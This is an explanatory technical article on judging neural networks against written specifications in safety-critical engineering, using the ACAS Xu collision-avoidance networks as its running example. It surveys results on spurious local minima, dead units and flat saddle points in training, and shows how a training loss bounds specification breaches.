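# Specification compliance of neural networks in safety-critical engineering, and the effect of sub-optimal training

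## What does it mean to judge a neural network by a specification?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, which a computer program sets from examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, control machines, and replace calculations that would take too much memory or time. In safety-critical engineering, where a system's failure can injure or kill people, a component is acceptable only if it meets its specification, a written statement of what it must do over a stated range of inputs. The component complies if it meets that specification and its makers can show this with evidence as strong as the rules require.

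Training aims to lower a number called the loss, usually an average error over the examples, rather than to meet the specification. It may stop before the loss is as low as it could be. Whether training found the best network available is therefore a separate question from whether the network complies.

### Networks and training

A network consists of layers of nodes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the standard form. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Layer $i$ then computes

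$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$$

where $V_i$ lists the values in the layer, $W_i$ holds the weights and $B_i$ the biases. (People often say "the weights" for both.) Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and within any one pattern it is a plain linear function.

Training starts from random weights, with which the network performs badly. The loss measures how badly:

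$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $y_i$ is the desired output for example $x_i$, and $\ell$ is a penalty such as the squared difference. Gradient descent computes the slope of $L$ with respect to every weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces $L$, and repeats this many thousands of times. The random choices in a run, such as the starting weights, come from a random-number generator, and the seed is the number that determines them. Runs that differ only in their seed generally end with different weights.

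A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. A spurious local minimum is a setting whose loss no small change can reduce, even though a setting with lower loss exists elsewhere. Gradient descent can in principle settle there because it uses only the local slope. Sub-optimal training is any training that ends above the lowest loss the network could reach, whether because of a spurious local minimum, an early stop or a badly chosen step size.

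None of these terms refers to a specification. A network with too few weights for its task will break a strict specification even at the global minimum of its loss. A network whose training stopped well above that minimum may still comply, if its remaining errors occur where the specification allows them.

### How engineers judge conventional software

Aircraft safety analysis starts with the whole aircraft and works down. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how analysts list the ways each function could fail, rank the failures by severity, and refine the design until they reach components whose insides they no longer analyse for safety. They set requirements for these components, which include airborne software, and the developers must show that the implementation meets them. DO-178B, the guideline Rushby discusses, lists 66 objectives for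 the most critical software, including a documented trail from requirements to code and tests.

Regulators tolerate a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing only at a probability of around $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. However, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines deliberately avoid assigning failure probabilities to software and instead call for more rigorous development where an error would have worse consequences.

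Correctness in this sense is always relative to a written specification. A program or neural network can fully satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. Rushby attributes most software errors to incorrect requirements.

### What breaks when the behaviour comes from examples

Conventional assurance techniques assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the central difficulty is that such explanations do not readily extend to a system that learned its task. Training sets a neural network's weights, so no engineer chose any individual weight for a reason.

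Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) describe three problems in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*. First, tracing a requirement to the lines of code that implement it has no obvious counterpart in a network's layers of numbers. Second, aviation software must pass tests that thoroughly exercise its branching logic, under a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. A network with a smooth activation function such as the arctangent has no branches, so a single test satisfies the criterion. A ReLU network has a branch in every unit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, which makes full coverage impractical. Third, part of the specification is implicit in the training data, so nobody can review it line by line.

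The FAA separates "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting. A learned network is a fixed function, so its errors are systematic, as Pai points out. An input that produces a wrong answer once will produce the same wrong answer every time. It therefore makes sense to ask exactly which inputs the network gets wrong.

### An early set of criteria

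In the early 2000s, when neural networks in safety-related roles were limited to giving advice, Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* set out what a safety argument for a network would have to establish. The top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function. Four goals sit under it: the network maps inputs to outputs correctly, its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, it tolerates faults in its inputs, and it does not create hazardous outputs. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one "outside a specified set or target function".

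Kurd and Kelly also list training problems that a safety case has to overcome, including learning that settles in local minima instead of the global one and the difficulty of deciding when to stop. Their goals, however, all concern behaviour, and no criterion requires the network to be the best that training could find. They complained that existing work improved average performance on test sets and called this a contribution to safety. Later evidence from aviation supports their complaint.

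### The running example: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision avoidance systems. It includes ACAS Xa, for aircraft with crews, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu was designed. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities and every outcome carries a penalty or reward. An algorithm called dynamic programming then computed a score for every action in every situation.

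Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle $\theta$ at which it lies, its relative heading $\psi$, the speeds of both aircraft, the time $\tau$ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system scores five possible advisories and issues the one with the best score. "Clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre is needed. The other four are weak turns to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

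The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues worked from a version thinned out by a factor of 180, which still had 120 million grid points and needed more than 2 GB. They estimated that older avionics could hold less than 120 MB. The latest variants of one widely used type of flight management computer still have only 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table. It had six hidden layers and about 600,000 coefficients, and took up 2.4 MB. To save computing time, they later divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of $\tau$ and previous advisory. Researchers have studied prototype networks of this design ever since.

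The table gives the required advisory for every state on the grid, which makes it an unusually complete specification for judging a network. Christensen and colleagues, who work with simplified open-source versions of the system, treat their tables as formal ground truth and require the component to give the table's advisory at every grid state. They call this requirement strictly stronger than an accuracy target. Developers normally hold back some examples to test how a network handles unfamiliar inputs, but here the same complete table serves for both training and testing, because the task is to compress a known function with as little loss as possible.

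The table is complete only at its grid points. Real encounters fall between them, where the original system uses the nearest entry and a network interpolates smoothly. Agreement with the table also does not show that an aircraft following it will stay safe, because that depends on whether the requirements are right.

### Four kinds of specification

**Agreement with a reference function.** Where a trusted function $g$ exists, the specification can require the network $f$ to stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it:

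$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For collision avoidance, the scores may vary slightly as long as the same advisory ranks first, so the tolerance on the advisory itself is zero. Julian and colleagues' single large network chose a different advisory than the table did in 2.02% of the 120 million states, which is about 2.4 million breaches.

The breaches are also unevenly spread. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the small prototype networks with the table point by point. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99% of states where it has "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where it requires a turn. Most states need no manoeuvre, so an average over all of them hides the failures in the region that matters most. The exact figures call for some caution,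 because part of the mismatch may reflect changes to the table. Boniol and colleagues' system has five tables of nearly 90 million states each, far more in total than the 120 million points that Julian and colleagues compressed. Boniol and colleagues also show that a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges repeated patterns, also saves space and stores every advisory exactly.

Engineers often cannot supply a full reference function but can state what must never happen. *SpecRepair* (2021) defines a property as a pair of sets, one of inputs and one of outputs. The property holds when the network maps every input in the first set to an output in the second.

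$$f(x) \in Y_\varphi \quad \text{for every } x \in X_\varphi$$

A specification is a list of such properties. Katz and colleagues wrote ten for the collision-avoidance prototypes. One covers an intruder straight ahead and closing. It applies when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The network must not give "clear of conflict" the best score for any input in that region. The region contains infinitely many points, so Katz and colleagues regard an earlier campaign of 1.5 million simulated encounters as insufficient and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers the whole region.

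Checking another of their properties revealed an input for which a network's output differed from the table. A third property, about distant and slow intruders, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the developers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The requirement therefore needed correcting, as one would expect from Rushby's remark about conventional software.

**A maximum failure rate.** Here the specification tolerates some wrong answers and limits how often they occur when inputs arrive with their natural frequencies. In Pai's notation, with $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal to 1 when the answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 otherwise,

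$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x) \le p$$

Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign with a probability below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. The system looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in at most one image in ten, the binomial formula gives a probability of roughly $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for seven or more misses, which is below the limit. The calculation assumes that misses in successive images are independent, which is doubtful when a sign is half covered in snow.

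A network can disagree with its reference and still fail less often. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found that their large network led to near mid-air collisions with a probability of $1.27 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $1.55 \times 10^{-4}$ for the reference table, even though the network departed from the table in millions of states. They attribute the lower rate to the network's smoother interpolation between grid points.

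**A requirement on the whole controlled system over time.** An advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the next input to the network. Write $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, f(s_t))$ for the motion of both aircraft from one second to the next. The requirement is that no path from an initial state ever reaches an unsafe one:

$$s_1 \in I \;\Rightarrow\; s_t \notin U \quad \text{for every } t \ge 1$$

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, treat any state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart as an initial state, and a state as unsafe if horizontal separation is less than 500 feet and no time is left before vertical separation is lost. They assume perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They still found encounters in which the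 prototype networks steered the aircraft into a near mid-air collision. Checking properties of single advisories cannot rule out such encounters, because a sequence of advisories that each look reasonable can still end in a collision. However, the finding does not by itself show that the training was at fault, because a perfect copy of the table would inherit any collision that the table's own advisories permit.

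### Tasks without a complete specification

A specification is easier to write for collision avoidance than for a network that must find the runway in a camera image. The image is a grid of brightness values, and nobody can write down which of all possible grids show a runway. A true function from images to answers presumably exists, but as Pai notes, it is usually unknown. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a research agenda, calls learned models "inherently unspecifiable" if one seeks a complete specification, and recommends partial specifications that state necessary conditions for correctness.

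The most common partial specification is robustness, which requires that small changes to an image leave the answer unchanged. A classifier can meet this requirement only near chosen images, not for all inputs at once, because its answer has to change somewhere between a runway and a field. Engineers can also judge the network by its failure rate, provided that the test images represent what the camera will capture in service.

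Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, argue that perception lacks properties to verify because nobody can formally specify the distribution of possible inputs. They propose taking a specification from a simulator. The simulator's settings record what is in each scene, so engineers can state a property over every image it could generate, not just those they tested. A proof of such a property covers the simulator's scenes, but engineers would still have to argue separately that the real airport looks like one of them.

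## Does training find the best network available?

There is usually no way to be sure that training has found the best network. No one has proved that ordinary training reaches the lowest possible loss in a network of practical size, and for several kinds of network there are proofs that it can fail to do so, or almost always fails. The remaining loss is often small, however.

### The hope that local minima are harmless

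Early encouraging results concerned linear networks, which have layers of weights but no activation function. Such a network can compute only a linear function, but its loss still has a complicated shape because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Baldi and Hornik proved that every local minimum of a two-layer linear network is global, and Kawaguchi later extended the result to any depth (reviewed in Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*). According to *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022), researchers then conjectured that networks with ReLUs and similar activations would behave similarly, and that this was a main reason training works so well.

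A network with one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units can have spurious local minima even when it has at least as many units as training examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) showed this with a counterexample in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, disproving a classical theorem. Other theorems do prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in extremely wide networks, but Ding and colleagues point out that those available in 2019 apply only if the number of units grows at least as the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is on the order of $10^{18}$ units.

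### How to construct a spurious minimum

The smallest example has one unit, one weight and one training example:

$$L(w) = \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(w)\big)^2$$

The best weight is $w = 1$, where the loss is zero. For any negative $w$, the unit outputs zero, the loss is 1 and its slope is zero. Gradient descent that starts at a negative $w$ therefore never changes it.

In *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, He, Wang and Tao (2020) construct a suboptimal local minimum for ReLU networks of any depth. They choose the biases so that every hidden unit is active on every training example. The network then computes a linear function on those examples, and still does after any small change to the weights. They set the weights to give the best linear fit, so no small change can lower the loss. Weights further away give a lower loss, because a ReLU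 network can also represent nonlinear functions.

The proof requires only mild conditions: a linear model cannot fit the data, all examples are distinct, and the hidden layers are wider than the output layer. It also restricts the activation function, but this excludes little besides the absolute value. The collision-avoidance networks meet these conditions, since the table is far from linear and the networks have only five outputs. Their loss therefore has infinitely many spurious minima.

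Christof and Kowalczyk extended the result to every continuous, non-polynomial activation function with a straight segment. They showed that the loss at these minima equals that of the best linear fit or, if the activation function has a flat segment as the ReLU does, that of the best constant. In a network with $m$ weights, the constant-fit minima form a set of dimension at least $m - 1$, so they are not isolated points. Ding and colleagues covered smooth activation functions at any width and depth, although for deep networks their construction works only with specially chosen target outputs.

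None of this shows that training ever ends at such a point. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Training reduced the loss of a fully connected network from 4.60 to 0.006 when it started from the usual random weights. When they started the same kind of network at a point that imitates a linear classifier, as in the construction above, the loss fell only from 1.5702 to 1.5699. When they instead added 20 to all the starting biases, training ended at a loss of 2.33, about what a network gets by giving all ten classes equal probability. They conclude that poor minima are easy to find with badly chosen settings, and that practitioners avoid these minima because they have refined their starting weights and optimisers over many years.

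### Where training ends from random starts

In at least one simple setting, ordinary random starts do lead to spurious minima, and often. Researchers fix one network, called the teacher, and use it to generate the desired outputs. They then train a second network of the same form, the student, to reproduce them. A student with at least as many units as the teacher can match it exactly, so the lowest reachable loss is zero and any run that settles above zero has missed the global minimum. With a single hidden layer, the student and its loss are

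$$\phi(x, W) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x), \qquad L(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\phi(x,W) - \phi(x,W^*))^2\big]$$

where $W^*$ holds the teacher's weights and the inputs $x$ follow a normal distribution. Taking the average over the whole distribution amounts to training on unlimited data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a poor result.

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of teacher and student sizes up to 20 units. Where a run settled at a loss clearly above zero, they used high-precision arithmetic to check that the slope was almost zero and that the loss curved upwards in every direction. Bounds on both quantities imply that a true local minimum lies nearby, in their cases within a distance of about two millionths. This proved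 that spurious minima exist when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 units. With fewer than six units, gradient descent always seemed to reach the global minimum. With six or more, the share of runs that ended at spurious minima grew with the size of the network. That share was much smaller when the student had one unit more than the teacher, and with two or more extra units Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima.

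*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes the trapped networks. With normally distributed inputs, the loss depends only on how strongly each student unit's weights overlap with those of each teacher unit and of the other student units. Huang and colleagues could therefore follow training through equations for these overlaps, whatever the number of inputs. They did so from 10,000 random starts, using a teacher of 17 units with mutually perpendicular weight vectors.

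The final losses clustered at a few discrete levels, each corresponding to a number of "anti-aligned" student units. An anti-aligned unit points roughly away from the teacher unit it should match, so it tends to be on when that unit is off, and vice versa. This causes a large error, and the correctly aligned units shift to offset it until the slope of the loss is zero. Turning the anti-aligned unit around would then increase the loss at first, because the other units have adjusted to its error. Each additional anti-aligned unit requires more compensation, until no stable arrangement remains.

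The share of runs that ended with each number of anti-aligned units depended heavily on the width of the student:

| Anti-aligned units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

With no spare units, seven runs in eight missed a solution the network could represent perfectly. To see why extra units help, Huang and colleagues took networks that had settled at a spurious minimum, disturbed the weights slightly and let gradient descent continue. Networks with 17 units returned to the same point. When a network had an extra unit that was initially inactive, the disturbance activated it and the weights moved away. The extra unit had turned the old minimum into a saddle point, where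 the slope is zero but some direction still leads downhill.

One extra unit removes all minima with a single anti-aligned unit. Minima with two or more such units can remain, in arrangements that occur only in the wider network. The exact benefit of a second extra unit is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison of training methods, also with 10,000 starts, Huang and colleagues report that plain gradient descent with 19 units reached the global minimum in 77.5% of runs, or 99.48% when the output weights were trained too, both still far above 13%.

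These results are hard to apply directly to an engineering task. The student networks have one hidden layer and idealised inputs, whereas the collision-avoidance networks have six hidden layers. More importantly, the collision-avoidance networks learn from a lookup table rather than a teacher network, so nobody knows how many units would reproduce the table exactly or whether a given network has more than it needs.

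### Minima that no width removes

Adding units helps a lot, but it does not always remove every spurious minimum, even in the simple teacher-student setting. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, October 2026) proves this with a teacher that has two inputs and three units of equal strength, pointing at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For this teacher, the loss has a spurious local minimum at every student width from three upwards.

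They first found such a minimum for a student network with three units. Splitting one of its units into several copies that point in the same direction and share its strength gives another local minimum, so repeated splitting produces a spurious minimum at any larger width. The theorem is compatible with the results of Huang and colleagues because it establishes that such minima exist, not how often training ends in one.

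A change to the network's design can succeed where width fails. A skip connection carries the inputs directly to the output through weights of their own, so that the network adds a linear function to the result of its hidden layer. To see why this matters, write the ReLU as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}|z| + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

Every plain network is therefore a sum of absolute-value terms plus a linear function, and its loss splits into an error in each part. The same weights control both errors, so a change that reduces one can increase the other, and training can get stuck. With a skip connection, the linear part has its own weights and can always be corrected separately, so only the error in the absolute-value part matters.

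Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this removes the spurious minima under certain conditions. The teacher's output weights must be positive, the directions of its units must all lie in one plane, and the student must be at least as wide as the teacher. The theorem covers only minima where the student's output weights are not negative. They conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary. The theorem describes the shape of the loss but does not show that gradient descent or any other method will reach the minimum.

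### Why common optimisers miss the global minimum

Spurious minima may exist without training ever reaching them, so the most direct results are about the training process itself. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, studied ReLU networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step. Their theorem also covers Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, and several other common methods. If $w_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps, then

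$$\Pr\Big(\inf_{t} L(w_t) > \inf_{w} L(w)\Big) \to 1$$

as the network grows wider or deeper. In words, the probability that training never gets all the way down to the lowest possible loss approaches certainty. It does so at least exponentially fast, and no choice of step sizes prevents it.

The cause is inactive units, often called dead units. A unit in the first hidden layer is inactive if its weighted sum is negative for every input in the permitted range. It always outputs zero, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero. Gradient methods therefore leave those weights unchanged, and a unit that starts inactive stays inactive.

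Random starting weights give every unit some chance of starting inactive, and in a wide layer a few almost certainly will. If the chance were 1% per unit, for example, a layer of 1,000 units would have about a 99.7% probability of containing at least three inactive ones. Do and colleagues prove that three inactive units raise the lowest loss a network can reach, provided that the lowest loss it can reach with all its units is above zero.

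That proviso is the theorem's main assumption. Three dead units do no harm in a network that could fit its training examples perfectly without them. Many large networks have this spare capacity, so the theorem does not apply to them. It probably does apply to the collision-avoidance networks, because a 2.4 MB network is unlikely to reproduce every score in a table of 120 million entries exactly. Even so, the theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger networks and gives no probability for one network of a given size.

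The result also does not show how much loss remains. Losing three units out of a thousand may not matter much. Do and colleagues stress that their result does not mean training fails. They argue that if training succeeds, it must do so by reaching losses strictly above the minimum but close to it.

*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves a companion result about the average error over all possible inputs instead of the training examples. For any fully connected network whose activation function has a flat segment, training has a nonzero probability of missing the optimum. If every unit in one layer is inactive, the network gives the same output for every input, and training cannot change this. The probability may be negligible: if each unit has a 1% chance of being inactive, a layer of 50 units would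 be entirely inactive once in $10^{100}$ starts. But a network that is extremely deep relative to its width will almost certainly have at least one such layer.

### Flat saddle points and early stops

Training can also end at a high loss without reaching a local minimum. Near a saddle point the slope is close to zero, so gradient descent takes tiny steps. If the saddle is very flat, training may make no visible progress for so long that the engineers stop it.

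Furman and colleagues studied this in tree tensor networks, simplified networks that multiply their inputs together along the branches of a tree. They proved that when such a network can represent the target, every local minimum whose weights are the smallest that produce the same function is a global minimum. Yet these networks can represent functions that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of $n$ bits is odd or even. No gradient method can learn all parity functions in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of $n$.

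For parity, Furman and colleagues identified a saddle point $w_0$ at which the network has learned only part of the task. Near it, the loss satisfies

$$L(w) \ge L(w_0) - C\,\|w - w_0\|^{\,n/2+1}$$

for some constant $C$. With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so moving the weights by a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most $C \times 10^{-17}$. A downhill path exists, but at the start its slope is almost undetectable. Parity is equally hard for ReLU networks. Whether flat saddles are the reason there too remains unproved, and a smooth engineering function may well be much easier to learn than parity.

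Huang and colleagues tested a form of gradient descent that keeps the student's weight vectors perpendicular and of fixed length. This rules out the spurious minima described earlier, because the aligned units cannot change their length to compensate for an anti-aligned one. The runs still failed to settle within 12 million steps. When only the length was fixed, many students with two extra units lingered near saddle points.

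Step size can also cause sub-optimal training. Do and colleagues cite a proof that Adam and related methods never converge to any point if the step size does not shrink towards zero. These causes need different remedies. More steps can eventually get a run past a saddle point, and smaller steps can help one that keeps jumping around a minimum. Neither will fix a dead unit or get a network out of a true local minimum. Those problems usually require a new starting point or a different design.

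### Training methods with a guarantee

A few methods provably reach the global minimum, under conditions that most applications do not meet. One is to rewrite training as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) summarises how this works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Each unit is on for some training examples and off for the others. If these on-off patterns are fixed, the network's output is linear in each layer's weights. Pilanci and Ergen used this in 2020 to construct a convex problem with an equivalent solution.

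The number of patterns makes this method difficult to use. With $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, a unit can have on the order of $\min(n^d, 2^n)$ patterns. Each of the 45 small collision-avoidance networks has five inputs and about 2.7 million examples, if the 120 million table entries are divided equally. A unit could therefore have around $10^{32}$ patterns, and the method would still cover only one hidden layer, while these networks have six.

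Boursier and colleagues also asked how wide a network must be before ordinary training with weight decay becomes easy. They divided the space of weights into regions where the neurons' on-off patterns are fixed. Once the width exceeds roughly the number of patterns, almost every region contains a global minimum and no spurious minima. For at least one type of data, a much smaller width is not enough. Without weight decay, a width of about $n/d$ is enough to make regions with spurious minima rare. Weight decay raises the requirement because many networks fit the data but very few do so with the smallest weights. Even at the larger width, training that starts from very small weights can end in a spurious minimum.

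Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, changes the training method instead and obtains a guarantee for networks of any depth. Ordinary training adjusts all layers together. Akiyama introduces a separate variable, written here as $h_j^{(i)}$, for the output that layer $j$ should have on example $i$. With $L$ layers, the quantity to minimise is

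$$\sum_{i}\big(y_i - W_L\, h_{L-1}^{(i)}\big)^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i}\sum_{j<L}\big\|h_j^{(i)} - \sigma\big(W_j\, h_{j-1}^{(i)}\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $h_0^{(i)}$ is the input $x_i$, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The first term measures the error of the final output, and the second measures how far each layer's output is from its intended values. The algorithm works backwards from the output, adjusting the last layer's weights, then the values that layer should receive, then the weights of the layer before, and so on to the first layer. Each step is a much simpler problem than training the whole network, and Akiyama proves that repeating the cycle makes the total as small as desired.

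The proof requires an activation function that always slopes upwards, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary ReLU networks need skip connections between layers and a fixed output layer. In a test with 500 examples, 600 inputs and four hidden layers, the loss fell steadily for both kinds of network. When Akiyama removed the skip connections from the ReLU network, training did not converge.

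The strictest condition is that there are no more training examples than the network has inputs, and that no example is a weighted sum of the others. Linear regression can then fit the examples exactly, which rules out the spurious minima that He and colleagues constructed, because those require data that no linear model can fit. Akiyama notes that with more examples than inputs the algorithm still behaves well but may leave some error in the first layer. A collision-avoidance network does not meet the condition, because it has five inputs and millions of examples.

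## How does a poor minimum lead to a breach of the specification?

Training that ends above the lowest reachable loss leaves avoidable error on some inputs. Whether that error breaches the specification depends on its size, which inputs it affects and what error the specification allows. When the specification limits the difference between the network and a reference function, two short inequalities give part of the answer.

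### From the loss to individual errors

Let $e(x) = f(x) - g(x)$ be the network's error at input $x$, and let the loss be half the mean squared error over the specified inputs:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)^2\big]$$

The average of $e(x)^2$ is then $2L$. The largest value in a collection is at least as large as the average, so

$$\max_x |e(x)| \ge \sqrt{2L}$$

If the specification tolerates only errors below $\sqrt{2L}$, the network will violate it. For example, if training gets stuck at a loss of 0.02, the network has an error of at least 0.2 somewhere and cannot meet a tolerance of 0.1. Each of the discrete loss levels that Huang and colleagues found therefore sets its own lower limit on the worst error.

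The loss also limits how common large errors can be. Every input whose error exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ contributes more than $\varepsilon^2$ to the average, which gives

$$\Pr\big(|e(x)| > \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{2L}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With a loss of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the network can breach the specification on at most 2% of inputs. However, the inequality does not rule out breaches or limit how bad they can be.

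*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) defines a loss as sound if a low value guarantees that the network meets the specification, and complete if every network that meets the specification has a correspondingly low loss. When the specification is an error tolerance $\varepsilon$, half the mean squared error, $L$, is complete because every compliant network has $L \le \varepsilon^2/2$, but it is not sound because the average can be small even when an individual error exceeds $\varepsilon$.

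For a finite table, a low enough loss guarantees compliance, but it has to be extremely low. With $N$ entries, the largest error is at most $\sqrt{N}$ times the root-mean-square error, which equals $\sqrt{2L}$. The large collision-avoidance network of Julian and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of 0.923 over the table's 600 million scores, so at least one score is wrong by 0.923 or more, and at most 3.4% are wrong by more than 5. For the root-mean-square error on its own to guarantee that every score was within 1 of its table value, it would have to be below about 0.00004.

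Both inequalities assume that the loss is an average over the inputs in the specification, but engineers measure an average over training examples. A high training loss proves a breach if the examples lie within the specified range and have correct labels, because at least one example must have a large error. A low training loss limits only the share of training examples that breach the specification.

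### A network that gets stuck

A network with two ReLU units and no biases is small enough to follow completely. It has to learn the absolute value $|x|$ for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$$

The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$ solve the task exactly, with one unit for each side of zero.

Suppose both weights start small and positive. For positive $x$ both units are on and the output is $(w_1 + w_2)x$. For negative $x$ both are off and the output is zero. The loss is

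$$L = \frac{1}{4}\left[\int_0^1 (w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 x^2\,dx + \int_{-1}^0 x^2\,dx\right] = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + 1}{12}$$

The slope of the loss with respect to either weight is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)/6$. Gradient descent with small steps therefore raises both weights by equal amounts until they add up to 1, and stops there with a loss of 1/12. The trained network gives the right answer for every positive input and zero for every negative one. Its error exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 for all inputs below −0.05, which make up 47.5% of the range, and reaches 1 at $x = -1$.

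The inequalities hold here but are loose. They guarantee a maximum error of at least 0.41, while the true maximum is 1. They allow errors above 0.5 on up to 67% of inputs, while the true share is 25%.

This is a spurious local minimum, because after any small change both weights are still positive and the formula still gives at least 1/12. Both units are off for the negative inputs, so their large errors cannot affect the weights, and the positive inputs have no error left to correct. Training on random batches does not help, because every example has a gradient of zero. The weights could escape without ever raising the loss if weight shifted from the second unit to the first until $w_2$ reached zero, and $w_2$ then became negative. Gradient descent does not take this path because the loss is flat along the first part of it.

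If the weights start with opposite signs, each unit fits one side and the loss falls to zero. If both start negative, the result is the mirror image of the first case. So half of all runs with small random starting weights of either sign end in the poor minimum. A larger network of this kind fails only if all its starting weights have the same sign. With ten units, this happens in one run in $2^9 = 512$.

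Larger networks can fail in similar ways. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses bias-free networks in which both layers train. In these networks, the starting sign of a unit's output weight determines which of two opposite directions the unit moves towards. In *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) trained networks with ten layers of two units to learn $|x|$ between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$. In about 90% of runs, whichever common optimiser they used, the trained network output the average value, about 0.87, for every input. Such a network exceeds an error tolerance of 0.05 on 94% of inputs.

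Extra units do not always help as much as in the ten-unit example. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, studied a common choice of starting weights that puts every bend in the network's graph at $x = 0$. For a large class of data sets, the bends almost certainly never move past the examples nearest zero, even as the network and the data set grow together. The trained network then fits one straight line to the examples on each side of zero, however curved the target is.

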